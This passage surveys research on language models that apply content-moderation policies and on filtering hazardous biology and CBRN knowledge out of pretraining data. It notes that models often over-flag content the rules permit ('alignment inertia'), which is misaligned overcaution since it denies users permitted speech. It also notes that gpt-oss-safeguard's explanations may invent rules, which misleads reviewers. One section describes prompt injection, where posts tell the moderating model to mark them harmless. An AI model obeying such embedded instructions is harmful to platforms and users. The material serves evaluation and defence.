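OpenAI recommended the method to platforms in August 2023, using its GPT-4 model. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) promised to cut the time for developing a policy from months to hours, in these steps:

1. Experts write a policy and label a small "golden set" of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels.
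3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, and clarify the policy wherever it turns out to be ambiguous.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are satisfied with the policy.
5. If the platform has a lot of content, it can train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

The imaginary platform's drug rule shows how this works: "Do not sell, trade or give away prescription drugs. Discussing medicines, including their cost and disposal, is allowed." Suppose the golden set has six posts and the experts go through two rounds.

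| Post | Experts | Model, round 1 | Model, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 Adderall, $5 each, message me" | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| "Why does my inhaler cost $300?" | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| "Still have 14 of Dad's oxycodone. What do people do with these?" | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| "14 oxys left lol, message me if you know what to do with them" | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
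| "Anyone got spare Ritalin? Mine runs out Friday" | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| "Insulin pens, wrong type for me, free to any diabetic nearby" | allowed, then forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The model disagrees with the experts on three posts in round 1. It allows the Ritalin post because the rule bans supplying drugs but not asking for them, so the experts add "or ask for". It classifies the "14 oxys" post as a question about disposal, so they add the sentence "A post is an offer if the author has a drug left over and invites replies." The model's label for the insulin post is correct, because the rule plainly bans giving drugs away and the experts had let their sympathy decide. They correct their label instead of writing an exception for insulin.

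In round 2, the new sentence wrongly covers the bereaved son's post. The platform's guideline writers made the same mistake in the first example, and it affected thousands of labels before anyone could notice. This time the experts see it the same afternoon and replace "invites replies" with "asks readers to get in touch privately".

They noticed only because the golden set included a bereaved son's post. Without it, round 2 would have ended in perfect agreement on a bad rule. The experts wrote the final text to fit these six posts, so they should also test it on posts they haven't used.

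The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4's labels were about as good as those of lightly trained people. Well-trained moderators did better in every area tested, though often not by much.

The optional last step partly undoes the change of method because the small model learns from labels, without the policy text. A new rule therefore again requires new labels and retraining. GPT-4 can produce the labels quickly, but if it misreads a clause, the small model will learn the same error.

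### Rules as yes-or-no questions

A long policy asks a model to do several things at once. Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, instead split a policy into yes-or-no questions and combined the answers with a fixed piece of logic. For the revised drug rule, the questions might be:

- A: Is the post about a prescription drug?
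- B: Does the author offer to sell, trade or give it away, or have some left over and ask readers to get in touch privately?
- C: Does the author ask readers to supply it?

The post breaks the rule if A and (B or C). If the platform later decides to allow requests, it deletes C. A moderator handling an appeal can also see which answer led to the removal. But more questions give the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time, though a wrong answer doesn't always change the verdict.

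Mullick and colleagues at LinkedIn tested the method on the company's hate speech and commercial spam policies. At a precision of 95%, it found more violations than the methods they compared it with. *Asking For It* (2025) applied question answering to the rule lists of online communities, including those on Lemmy, a network where each community sets its own rules. Its models did worse on communities and rules that were not in their training data, but still better than earlier methods.

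### Writing for a model

By January 2024 Dave Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti had led civic integrity at Meta. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, gave six pieces of advice to people who write policies for models:

- Format the policy with headings, lists and bold type for defined terms.
- Put the most common categories first, which usually means starting with what is allowed. Move a category up if missing it would be especially costly.
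- Tell the model to work through the policy step by step.
- Define important terms once and use them consistently. If a hate speech policy doesn't list the protected groups, the model may overlook gender or add hobbyists.
- Use many narrow categories instead of one broad one, so that it is easier to find out what confused the model.
- For each category, give examples of what it excludes and what it includes, with the exclusions first.

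Their sample policy takes one sentence to exclude reclaimed slurs from its definition of a slur. The annotators of the tweet datasets had no such rule unless researchers added it.

The second piece of advice is a little worrying. Willner and Chakrabarti compare the categories to a stack of sieves, in which an item stops at the first one it fits. Two policies with the same categories in a different order can therefore produce different verdicts, and a user reading the policy would have no reason to think the order mattered. They also concede that policies written this way take a lot of work to maintain and can be hard for people to read. A platform may end up with one text for users and another for the model, as Facebook once had public standards and more detailed internal guidelines. The two texts can become inconsistent over time.

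In early 2024 they considered general-purpose models too slow and expensive for large-scale moderation, and hoped for small models that specialised in interpreting policies. Two such models appeared in late 2025.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download and modify the models. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about both before giving a verdict. OpenAI based the models on the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it had trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

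OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if it judged the text correctly under every policy. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on two public datasets.

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
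|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The percentages in the first column look low because the test is strict. With five policies and independent errors, 46% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. The training improved the 120-billion-parameter model's score by nearly 14 points on the test with several policies, but by less than three points on each public dataset. Those datasets largely cover familiar kinds of harm, so a model can do well on them without relying heavily on the policy.

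OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) names two limitations of models that read the policy: a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every post takes too much time and computing power for a large platform. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power.

OpenAI's solution is to run a fast classifier first. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pick out text on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to it. Safety Reasoner can correct false positives, such as a text that merely mentions a pathogen, but not false negatives, because it never receives the text that the fast classifier misses. If each stage independently finds 90% of violations, the two together find 81%.

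### CoPE

Chakrabarti, Willner and their colleagues built the kind of small model the two had hoped for. Their model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and answers in under 200 milliseconds with a single digit, 1 or 0, without giving reasons.

CoPE's developers wanted to prevent the model from relying on a general sense of what is offensive. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they then made three to five further versions of each policy, for instance by removing one protected group from a list. CoPE was trained on the same text labelled as a violation under one policy and as permitted under another, so a model that ignored the policy would get one of the two labels wrong.

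This training works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear passages, the researchers used a method they call *binocular labeling*:

1. They drafted a policy and had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrite it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both wordings.
3. The researchers set aside every text with matching labels and read only the mismatches, choosing the label that was more faithful to the policy.
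4. They revised the policy to remove the ambiguity and started again, until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

This saves a lot of reading. If rephrasing a clause changes the verdicts, the clause is probably unclear, and the method finds such clauses without anyone having to think of hard cases in advance. But matching labels show only that SafetyKit was consistent. If it misreads a clause the same way under both wordings, the labels match, nobody reads the text, and the error goes into the training data.

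The table gives F1 scores for CoPE and three other models. All the test sets except Ethos were the researchers' own.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 80% | 73% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 82% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | – | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% | 70% |
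| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% | 50% |

CoPE did at least as well as GPT-4o on every dataset, which is impressive for a model that Chakrabarti and colleagues put at about 1% of the size of frontier models. However, GPT-4o was already an old model when they published, and CoPE only matched it on Ethos, the one dataset in the table that other researchers had labelled. If SafetyKit's misreadings got into both the training labels and the team's own test labels, CoPE would have gained from reproducing them. The Ethos result is consistent with that, but Ethos also covers only one subject, which could explain the result instead.

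The researchers tested CoPE only in English and have not checked whether it treats demographic groups differently. They suggest that contradictory examples may reduce some biases, but this is untested.

### Instructions against past decisions on Bluesky

*ModerationBench*, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026, tested general-purpose models on a real platform's policy. It has 4,000 posts from Bluesky in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements.

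The researchers tested the models in two ways. In one, they gave each model instructions, ranging from short definitions of each label to the full policy with its principles, detailed rules and exceptions. In the other, they gave the same models the short definitions with examples: ten posts for each label from Bluesky's past decisions, and ten safe posts. These are the F1 scores on the random posts, using the full policy and the best way of choosing examples:

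| Model | Full policy | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Gemini found two-thirds of the violations with either method, but that is only about 18 posts, so small differences in the table mean little. The effect of examples on speed and cost is clearer. With examples, Gemma took more than six times as long and GPT-5.6 was about 32 times as expensive to run, largely because the models had to process all the images in the examples.

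The examples came from Bluesky's decisions, and the researchers disagreed with 16% of the ones they checked, so better examples might have reversed the result. Choosing the most similar past posts as examples made the models flag too many posts as rude.

The researchers found that 35% of the unlabelled lookalikes broke the rules. Bluesky had missed all of these, because the sample included only lookalikes it had not labelled. Gemini, given the full policy, caught 87% of them with a precision of 80%.

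Giving models detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, so a platform that gives a model only the names of its categories should expect many false positives. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers used those of Hive instead, the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels.

But 95 to 96% of the verdicts stayed the same however much of the policy a model received. Most posts are easy, and any two sensible policies would agree on them. When the researchers asked Gemma to cite the rules behind its verdicts on the posts Bluesky had labelled, it cited only half of the 177 rules. Many of the others may not have applied to any of the posts, and a citation doesn't prove that the rule caused the verdict. Still, a model could do well on this test if it had a good general sense of what is harmful and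 only occasionally used the policy's text.

Meta built Llama Guard 4 from the general-purpose Llama 4 and trained it to enforce a fixed safety taxonomy. On the random posts, it did worse than the ordinary Llama 4, with an F1 of 0.14 using its own taxonomy and 0.24 using Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, although only 2.7% were violations.

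### The same item under different rules

Researchers can test whether a model follows the written policy by keeping the item fixed and changing the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images and 28 policies. A medical policy, for example, allows nudity in an educational setting, while a family policy forbids it everywhere. The 2,000 cases showed each image under seven or eight combinations of policies on average.

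To separate perception from judgment, the researchers had three models answer factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and used the majority answer. A program then applied the policy's rules to these answers to determine the correct verdict. The verdict for an image could therefore change only if the policy changed.

The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs in which the same image is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. A model gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are correct. A model that judges only the image scores zero, and guessing at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

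| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |

GuardReasoner, a specialised safety model, almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes, yet it has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 and would look like the better moderator on an ordinary benchmark. People who did the task got 89% of individual verdicts right, so the policies were clear enough to apply.

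Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on matched pairs, much as Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory labels. They added a penalty for when the forbidding policy didn't produce a clearly higher score than the permitting one. When they removed this penalty but kept the extra training examples, F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. PolicyShiftGuard was 86% accurate on the kinds of policies it had trained on, but 70% accurate on other kinds. Gemini, without any of this training, got 78% of the unfamiliar cases right. A platform that often introduces new kinds of rules might therefore do better with Gemini, a general-purpose model, although PolicyShiftGuard had the higher Policy Shift Score on those cases.

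These scores don't show in which direction the models err. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 comments under four sets of rules, each for a different setting. The rules for shopping-site reviews forbid insults, for instance, while those for the chat alongside a video-game tournament allow most of them. Anything a set of rules did not forbid was allowed.

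The models did especially badly when a rule became more permissive. They kept flagging content that the rules they were given allowed but that their safety training had taught them to treat as harmful. Dong and colleagues call this *alignment inertia*. One of their examples is a question about pain during masturbation, posted in a health forum that permits sexual topics. A model with this fault removes the question as sexual content, much as Instagram's classifier removed the breast cancer photographs.

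Three language models produced most of the correct answers for this test, and people stepped in only when all three disagreed. If the three share the habit, some of the "correct" answers will be wrong in the same way, and the test will understate the problem. Dong and colleagues also excluded models that refused too often to complete the task.

### Exceptions and missing facts

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model's reasoning goes wrong. They took the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, broke them down into 93 simple rules, and recorded 92 relations between the rules, such as an exception overriding a ban. They then tested ten models on 2,166 combinations of image and text. In more than half of these, the right answer depended on a missing fact, such as the purpose of the post or whether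 its audience included children.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules affect one another | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether a fact is missing | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the audience and purpose are known | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly for every audience and purpose tried | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first four rows are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, and the last row is the percentage of cases. No model was best at everything. The experts answered only a sample of the cases.

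Models were better at identifying what a picture showed than at judging whether an exception allowed it. LLaVAGuard, a specialised safety model, scored 83.7 on rules about visible content, the highest of any model, but only 35.9 on rules about purpose. It scored zero at recognising that one rule overrides another. Such a model would detect the nudity in a cancer awareness post but would probably miss that an exception allows it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.4 on purpose and 72.9 on overriding rules.

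Lu and colleagues tested whether models get better at recognising missing facts when the rules and their relations are laid out for them. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got worse by 3.8 points. Clearer text alone evidently did not solve the problem for these models, though newer ones released since may do better.

A model's failure to recognise missing facts matters most when it removes posts automatically. A reviewer who doesn't know why someone posted a photograph can look at the account or pass the case on, but a model that fails to detect that this information is missing will decide anyway. The platform then won't know that a person should have reviewed the case.

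### Punctuation, bullet points and file formats

A model's verdict on the same item under the same rule can change depending on how the rule is written. Palla and her colleagues at Spotify tested this on 2,115 users' playlist requests. Moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as breaking a particular rule. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policy.

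A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one the least. Changing only the punctuation gave an accuracy of 78.90%, and shortening the phrasing gave 78.97%, but these two versions made different mistakes on the same requests. A team that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the edit had changed nothing, while some users would find the platform rejecting requests it used to accept. Gomez and colleagues found the same thing when they changed a classifier's random seed.

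Adding content such as facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, though not for every category. So policy writers should add rules and examples freely but keep the sentences short.

Palla and colleagues group their concerns into five challenges. The two technical ones are converting a policy into a prompt and the model's sensitivity to structure and format. The other three concern the people involved. Platforms may start to prefer rules that models handle well. Policy writers and engineers have to learn parts of each other's work. When content is wrongly removed, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the policy's wording, the model or the combination of the two.

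For the technical problems, they recommend testing each policy in several wordings and reporting the range of results. They also propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Jigsaw kept no such public record for Perspective. A prompt log is not enough if another company can change the model, but platforms can keep their own copy of gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE.

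### Old failures and new ones

The clearest advantage of a model that reads the policy is that it can apply a new rule without anyone relabeling old examples. It can also consider the rest of a page when a particular word appears, whereas C4's filter removed pages on same-sex marriage because they contained the word "sex".

A language model that reads the policy will still enforce a bad one. Harmless posts also still vastly outnumber forbidden ones, which is why about two-thirds of GPT-5.6's flags on random Bluesky posts were wrong. Reading the policy doesn't guarantee fair treatment of African American English either, since 18 of the 19 language models in Törnberg's test labelled it toxic more often. A sentence about dialect in the policy might help, but the results on permissive rules make that uncertain.

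The method also has problems that word lists and conventional classifiers don't. The policy and the post arrive in the same prompt, so a post can contain instructions to the model, such as to mark it as harmless. In a similar test, OpenAI used user messages to try to make the models print a phrase that their instructions forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 73% of the tests and the smaller one in 51%, each less often than the model it was built from. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat, not during moderation, so the rates for real posts may differ.

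A model's explanation can also mislead reviewers. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A reviewer who finds the explanation convincing may therefore uphold a removal based on a rule that isn't in the platform's policy.

Platforms may also change their rules to suit the models, as Palla and colleagues fear. CoPE already shows some of this pressure. Its developers left out any rule that required guessing an author's intentions, because people would not agree on the labels. To train a model like CoPE on its present ban on hacking lessons, YouTube would have to define the ban by something visible in the video, as its 2019 wording did, instead of by the teacher's intent.

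## Two published filters for hazardous knowledge

CoPE's developers could leave out rules that were too hard to label. People who filter hazardous knowledge have only one rule, and it is hard to label because they must decide which texts about biology, chemistry or nuclear physics would help someone build a weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic and EleutherAI each published such a filter, in enough detail to follow it from the definition of "hazardous" to the finished model. EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

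Both teams tested their models on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself, so researchers can discuss the results openly. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

### Anthropic: a written rule and invented documents

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their policy was a "constitution", a plain-language text defining what counts as harmful. They point readers to an earlier paper for an example but do not print their own, so outsiders can't check how it distinguishes, say, the history of a nerve agent from its chemistry.

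A language model wrote the labelled documents used to compare the classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. A version of the same model that does not refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. Each document's label came from the question it answered, so nobody had to read the documents to label them.

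They compared these methods:

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the constitution and the document | very high | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model that has learned from labelled examples | moderate | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text finds the document much more predictable than an ordinary model does | very high | lower |
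| FastText | Learns which words and word pairs go with harmful text | very low | lower |
| Named entities | Measures how densely the document uses names from a list | lowest | not measured |

The prompted classifier scored best, but running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan.

A classifier with an F1 score of 0.94 could still be wrong about most of the web documents it flags, because harmful documents are rare on the web. Suppose half of the test documents were harmful and precision and recall were both 0.94. The false-positive rate would then be 6%. In a corpus where 1% of documents are harmful, about 14% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

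The test documents were also much more clear-cut than web pages. A news report about a poisoning or a safety sheet for a laboratory chemical resembles neither an answer to a school biology question nor an answer to a question about weapons. The next experiment suggests that this difference mattered.

### The best scorer made the worst filter

Chen and colleagues judged the filters by training pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

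They tried the fine-tuned classifier alone and in two combinations. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained those names. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter useless, and the resulting models did slightly better on the WMDP questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

The researchers were surprised, since the prompted classifier had ranked first in the comparison. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the invented ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Either way, the wrong method ranked first on invented documents, and the researchers found this out only by training models, which is expensive.

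The team also used exam scores to choose the threshold, rather than counts of wrongly removed documents, which they did not publish. They plotted the loss of harmful knowledge against the loss of useful knowledge at different thresholds and selected 0.939.

WMDP was used in nearly every step. Its questions were the source of the harmful test documents, and its scores were used to choose between the filters, to help choose the threshold, and then to measure the result. Choosing the threshold that scores best on a benchmark tends to inflate the final score on that benchmark. A second set of questions, held back until the end, would have been a fairer test.

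### A third less harmful knowledge

At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered the model's accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Its accuracy above chance fell by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. If the published margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%.

The absolute numbers are small. Assume that a model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and otherwise guesses at random. With k for the share of answers it knows,

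accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k).

By this measure, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. The filter was tested on a medium-sized model that could answer few of these questions even unfiltered, so the result may not apply to a model that can answer most of them.

The tests of harmless abilities covered prose, computer code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately. None showed a significant drop at the chosen threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy. Testing chemistry and biology separately was useful because those scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. But MMLU's questions are general, so a model could answer them as well as before and still do much worse on questions about, for example, treating people exposed to a nerve agent.

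Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents the filter flagged and found that they matched the information the team wanted to remove. This is the study's most direct evidence about false positives, and it suggests that precision at this threshold was far better than 14%. But the team gives no sample size or error rate. They also omit the share of the corpus that the filter removed, so readers can't estimate how many harmless documents even a small error rate would remove. They report no search for harmful documents that the filter missed.

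### EleutherAI: an exam in place of a policy

EleutherAI limited its filter to biology and wrote no policy. It acknowledged that drawing a precise line around dual-use knowledge is difficult, set the problem aside, and took performance on WMDP's biology questions as its target. In effect, its rule was to remove text similar to the papers behind those questions.

WMDP had already sorted biology papers into two groups. One has 24,453 papers with the kind of knowledge the exam tests, including papers used to write its questions. The other has 66,360 papers on general biology and leaves out papers with keywords from the exam's topics. This makes the groups easy to tell apart, but it also removes the examples a classifier most needs, which are harmless papers on the same subjects as the hazardous ones.

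Scientific papers also make up only a small part of the web. To prepare the classifier for other kinds of text, the researchers had a small Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. A larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, then judged about 75,000 web pages that had triggered the blocklist. The training set had 198,184 documents:

| Source | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
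| Documents that WMDP's makers had sorted | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Llama's rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages that Llama judged | 6,485 | 53,051 |

A language model had written or labelled about 63% of these documents. Each rewrite kept the label of the original, so a lecture based on a hazardous paper would still count as hazardous even if it left out all the technical detail. The web pages partly make up for the missing borderline cases, because all of them had triggered the blocklist and Llama classified most of them as harmless. But this made Llama's labels the main guide to the hardest cases.

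### The blocklist and the escalation rule

Llama 3.3 70B also produced the blocklist. It read the 15,231 hazardous papers in the training set and picked out scientific terms that are rare in ordinary text. In a second round, it judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. The researchers then kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the hazardous papers, so a term could stay on the list even if most of its occurrences were in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, and a published sample includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

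Descriptions of what happens next differ. According to EleutherAI's paper, the filter escalates a document to a classifier if it contains two or more terms from the list. A later sentence implies that it takes more than two, and a diagram shows documents escalated for any blocked term. The group's summary first describes documents with two or more terms as rejected, then as escalated. Rejection and escalation both occurred, because the researchers built several versions of the filter.

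If one word in 10,000 is on the list, requiring two terms catches about 26% of 10,000-word papers, compared with 63% under C4's one-word rule. Long documents are still more likely to be caught than short ones. The classifier, a version of the small text-analysis model ModernBERT, adds to this effect because it reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

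The threshold was 0.0105. If the scores are read as probabilities, the filter removed any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. The researchers chose this value because it removed about 5% of the text for the final stage of training. They deliberately erred towards removing too much.

### Two filters called strong and weak

EleutherAI trained its models in two stages. The main stage used 500 billion tokens from 410 million web pages. The final stage used 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and the rest from scientific papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and answers.

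The *strong filter* used the blocklist alone in both stages and removed every document with two or more terms. The *weak filter* did the same in the main stage and brought in the classifier only for the final one. So in both of the models that the paper concentrates on, the blocklist alone decided what to remove from ten-elevenths of the training text. The researchers also trained versions with the classifier in both stages. The published shares of documents removed are:

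| Filter | Main stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

As the last two rows show, about 59% of the documents that the final stage removed at the low threshold of 0.0105 had scored below 0.5, so the classifier had rated them more likely harmless than hazardous.

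To make up for the removed text, the researchers trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. For the weak filter's final stage, they instead filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had escalated and the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Otherwise, a fall in biology scores could have come simply from training on less science. The added documents also gave the model more of the harmless biology that a blocklist tends to remove.

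Even with the classifier in both stages, the whole procedure added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training, and writing the artificial examples accounted for about half of that.

### How many harmless pages the blocklist removed

EleutherAI published precision and recall for the blocklist but not for ModernBERT. On test documents based on WMDP's collections, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. These figures imply that it flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in that set, most of which were general biology papers or rewrites of them. Precision fell to 44% when web pages were added to the test set.

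Even 44% is too high for the real corpus, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a larger share than in the corpus. The web pages that Llama labeled give a more realistic estimate. All of them had triggered the blocklist, but Llama labeled only 8,538 of the 74,865 pages in the training and test sets as hazardous. If these pages were a representative sample and Llama's labels were correct, the blocklist's precision on web pages was about 11%.

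This also gives a base rate of just under 1%, which is 11% of the 8.42% of pages that the blocklist flagged in the main stage. The filter with the classifier set to 0.5 removed a similar share, 0.94%, but this is not independent evidence because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

The blocklist removed about 34.5 million pages from the main stage. By this estimate, roughly 30 million of them did not contain the knowledge the researchers wanted to remove. The estimate depends on one language model's judgment, and nobody has checked it by hand.

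### Results on hazardous and ordinary questions

EleutherAI noticed that models can often answer WMDP questions without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. So the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version that measures how likely the model rates each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options together. Chen and colleagues do not report a similar correction, so some of the knowledge they measured may have been skill at guessing.

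The table gives the share of correct answers. The general tests are MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of common sense.

| Main stage | Final stage | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
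| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

With the answer options hidden, every filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the options shown, the weak filter cut the model's margin above chance by half, compared with a third in Anthropic's experiment. The two experiments used models and questions that were too different to show which filter was better.

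The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions differ by only a point or two, which could easily be chance, since the first test has fewer than 900 questions. So adding the classifier in the main stage, and letting harmless pages back in, reduced safety little, if at all, which is a good argument against using the blocklist alone.

The weak filter's higher general average is probably not a real benefit. The increase comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, which rose from 47% to 54%. In a separate check, briefly training the unfiltered model further on exam questions raised its LAMBADA score by almost ten points, so that score changes easily for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

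To test ordinary biology knowledge, EleutherAI used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and it described the filters' effects on general capabilities as minor. It left virology and medical genetics out of this test because they overlap too much with WMDP, and it also left them out of the test of subjects other than biology. Excluding them is reasonable for separating hazardous from ordinary knowledge, but a filter of this kind is likely to do the most harm to legitimate users in virology, and neither test would detect that harm.

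The group was surprised that removing around a tenth of the training data did so little damage, and took this as a sign that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This seems right for average performance on general exams, but a virologist or a vaccine developer can infer very little from it about how filtering affects a model's usefulness in their own work.

### How long the ignorance lasts

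EleutherAI was mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Its researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous papers to see whether this would restore the missing knowledge. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It failed after much less further training, even when that training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

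EleutherAI acknowledges in the conference version of its paper that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount. It expects the real obstacle to be getting good data, since the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. *DETER* (2026) reports a much less durable effect for a filter on medical text. At the largest size tested, about a billion parameters, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on medical abstracts after about 100,000 tokens of further training. But the two studies measured different things, and a model can learn to predict the wording of medical abstracts long before it can answer difficult questions about them.

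The filter also did not stop the models from understanding hazardous material. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A developer might therefore keep specialist material in a separate library and open it only to trusted users.

The WMDP score also has to serve as the measure of what the filter missed. EleutherAI argues that recall must have been high because the models' scores fell almost to chance. This is good evidence that the filter removed text resembling the papers the exam was based on. But those papers also supplied the blocklist and the classifier's hazardous examples, so the exam was unlikely to show whether the filter missed kinds of hazardous text that the papers did not cover.

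### Basketball, oil prices and Crohn's disease

EleutherAI's researchers looked at harmless documents that the filter had removed. They read a few random samples from each source and printed two from each of six sources. These samples came from the final stage, after the classifier had reviewed the documents the blocklist had flagged. The researchers did not measure error rates on the training text itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

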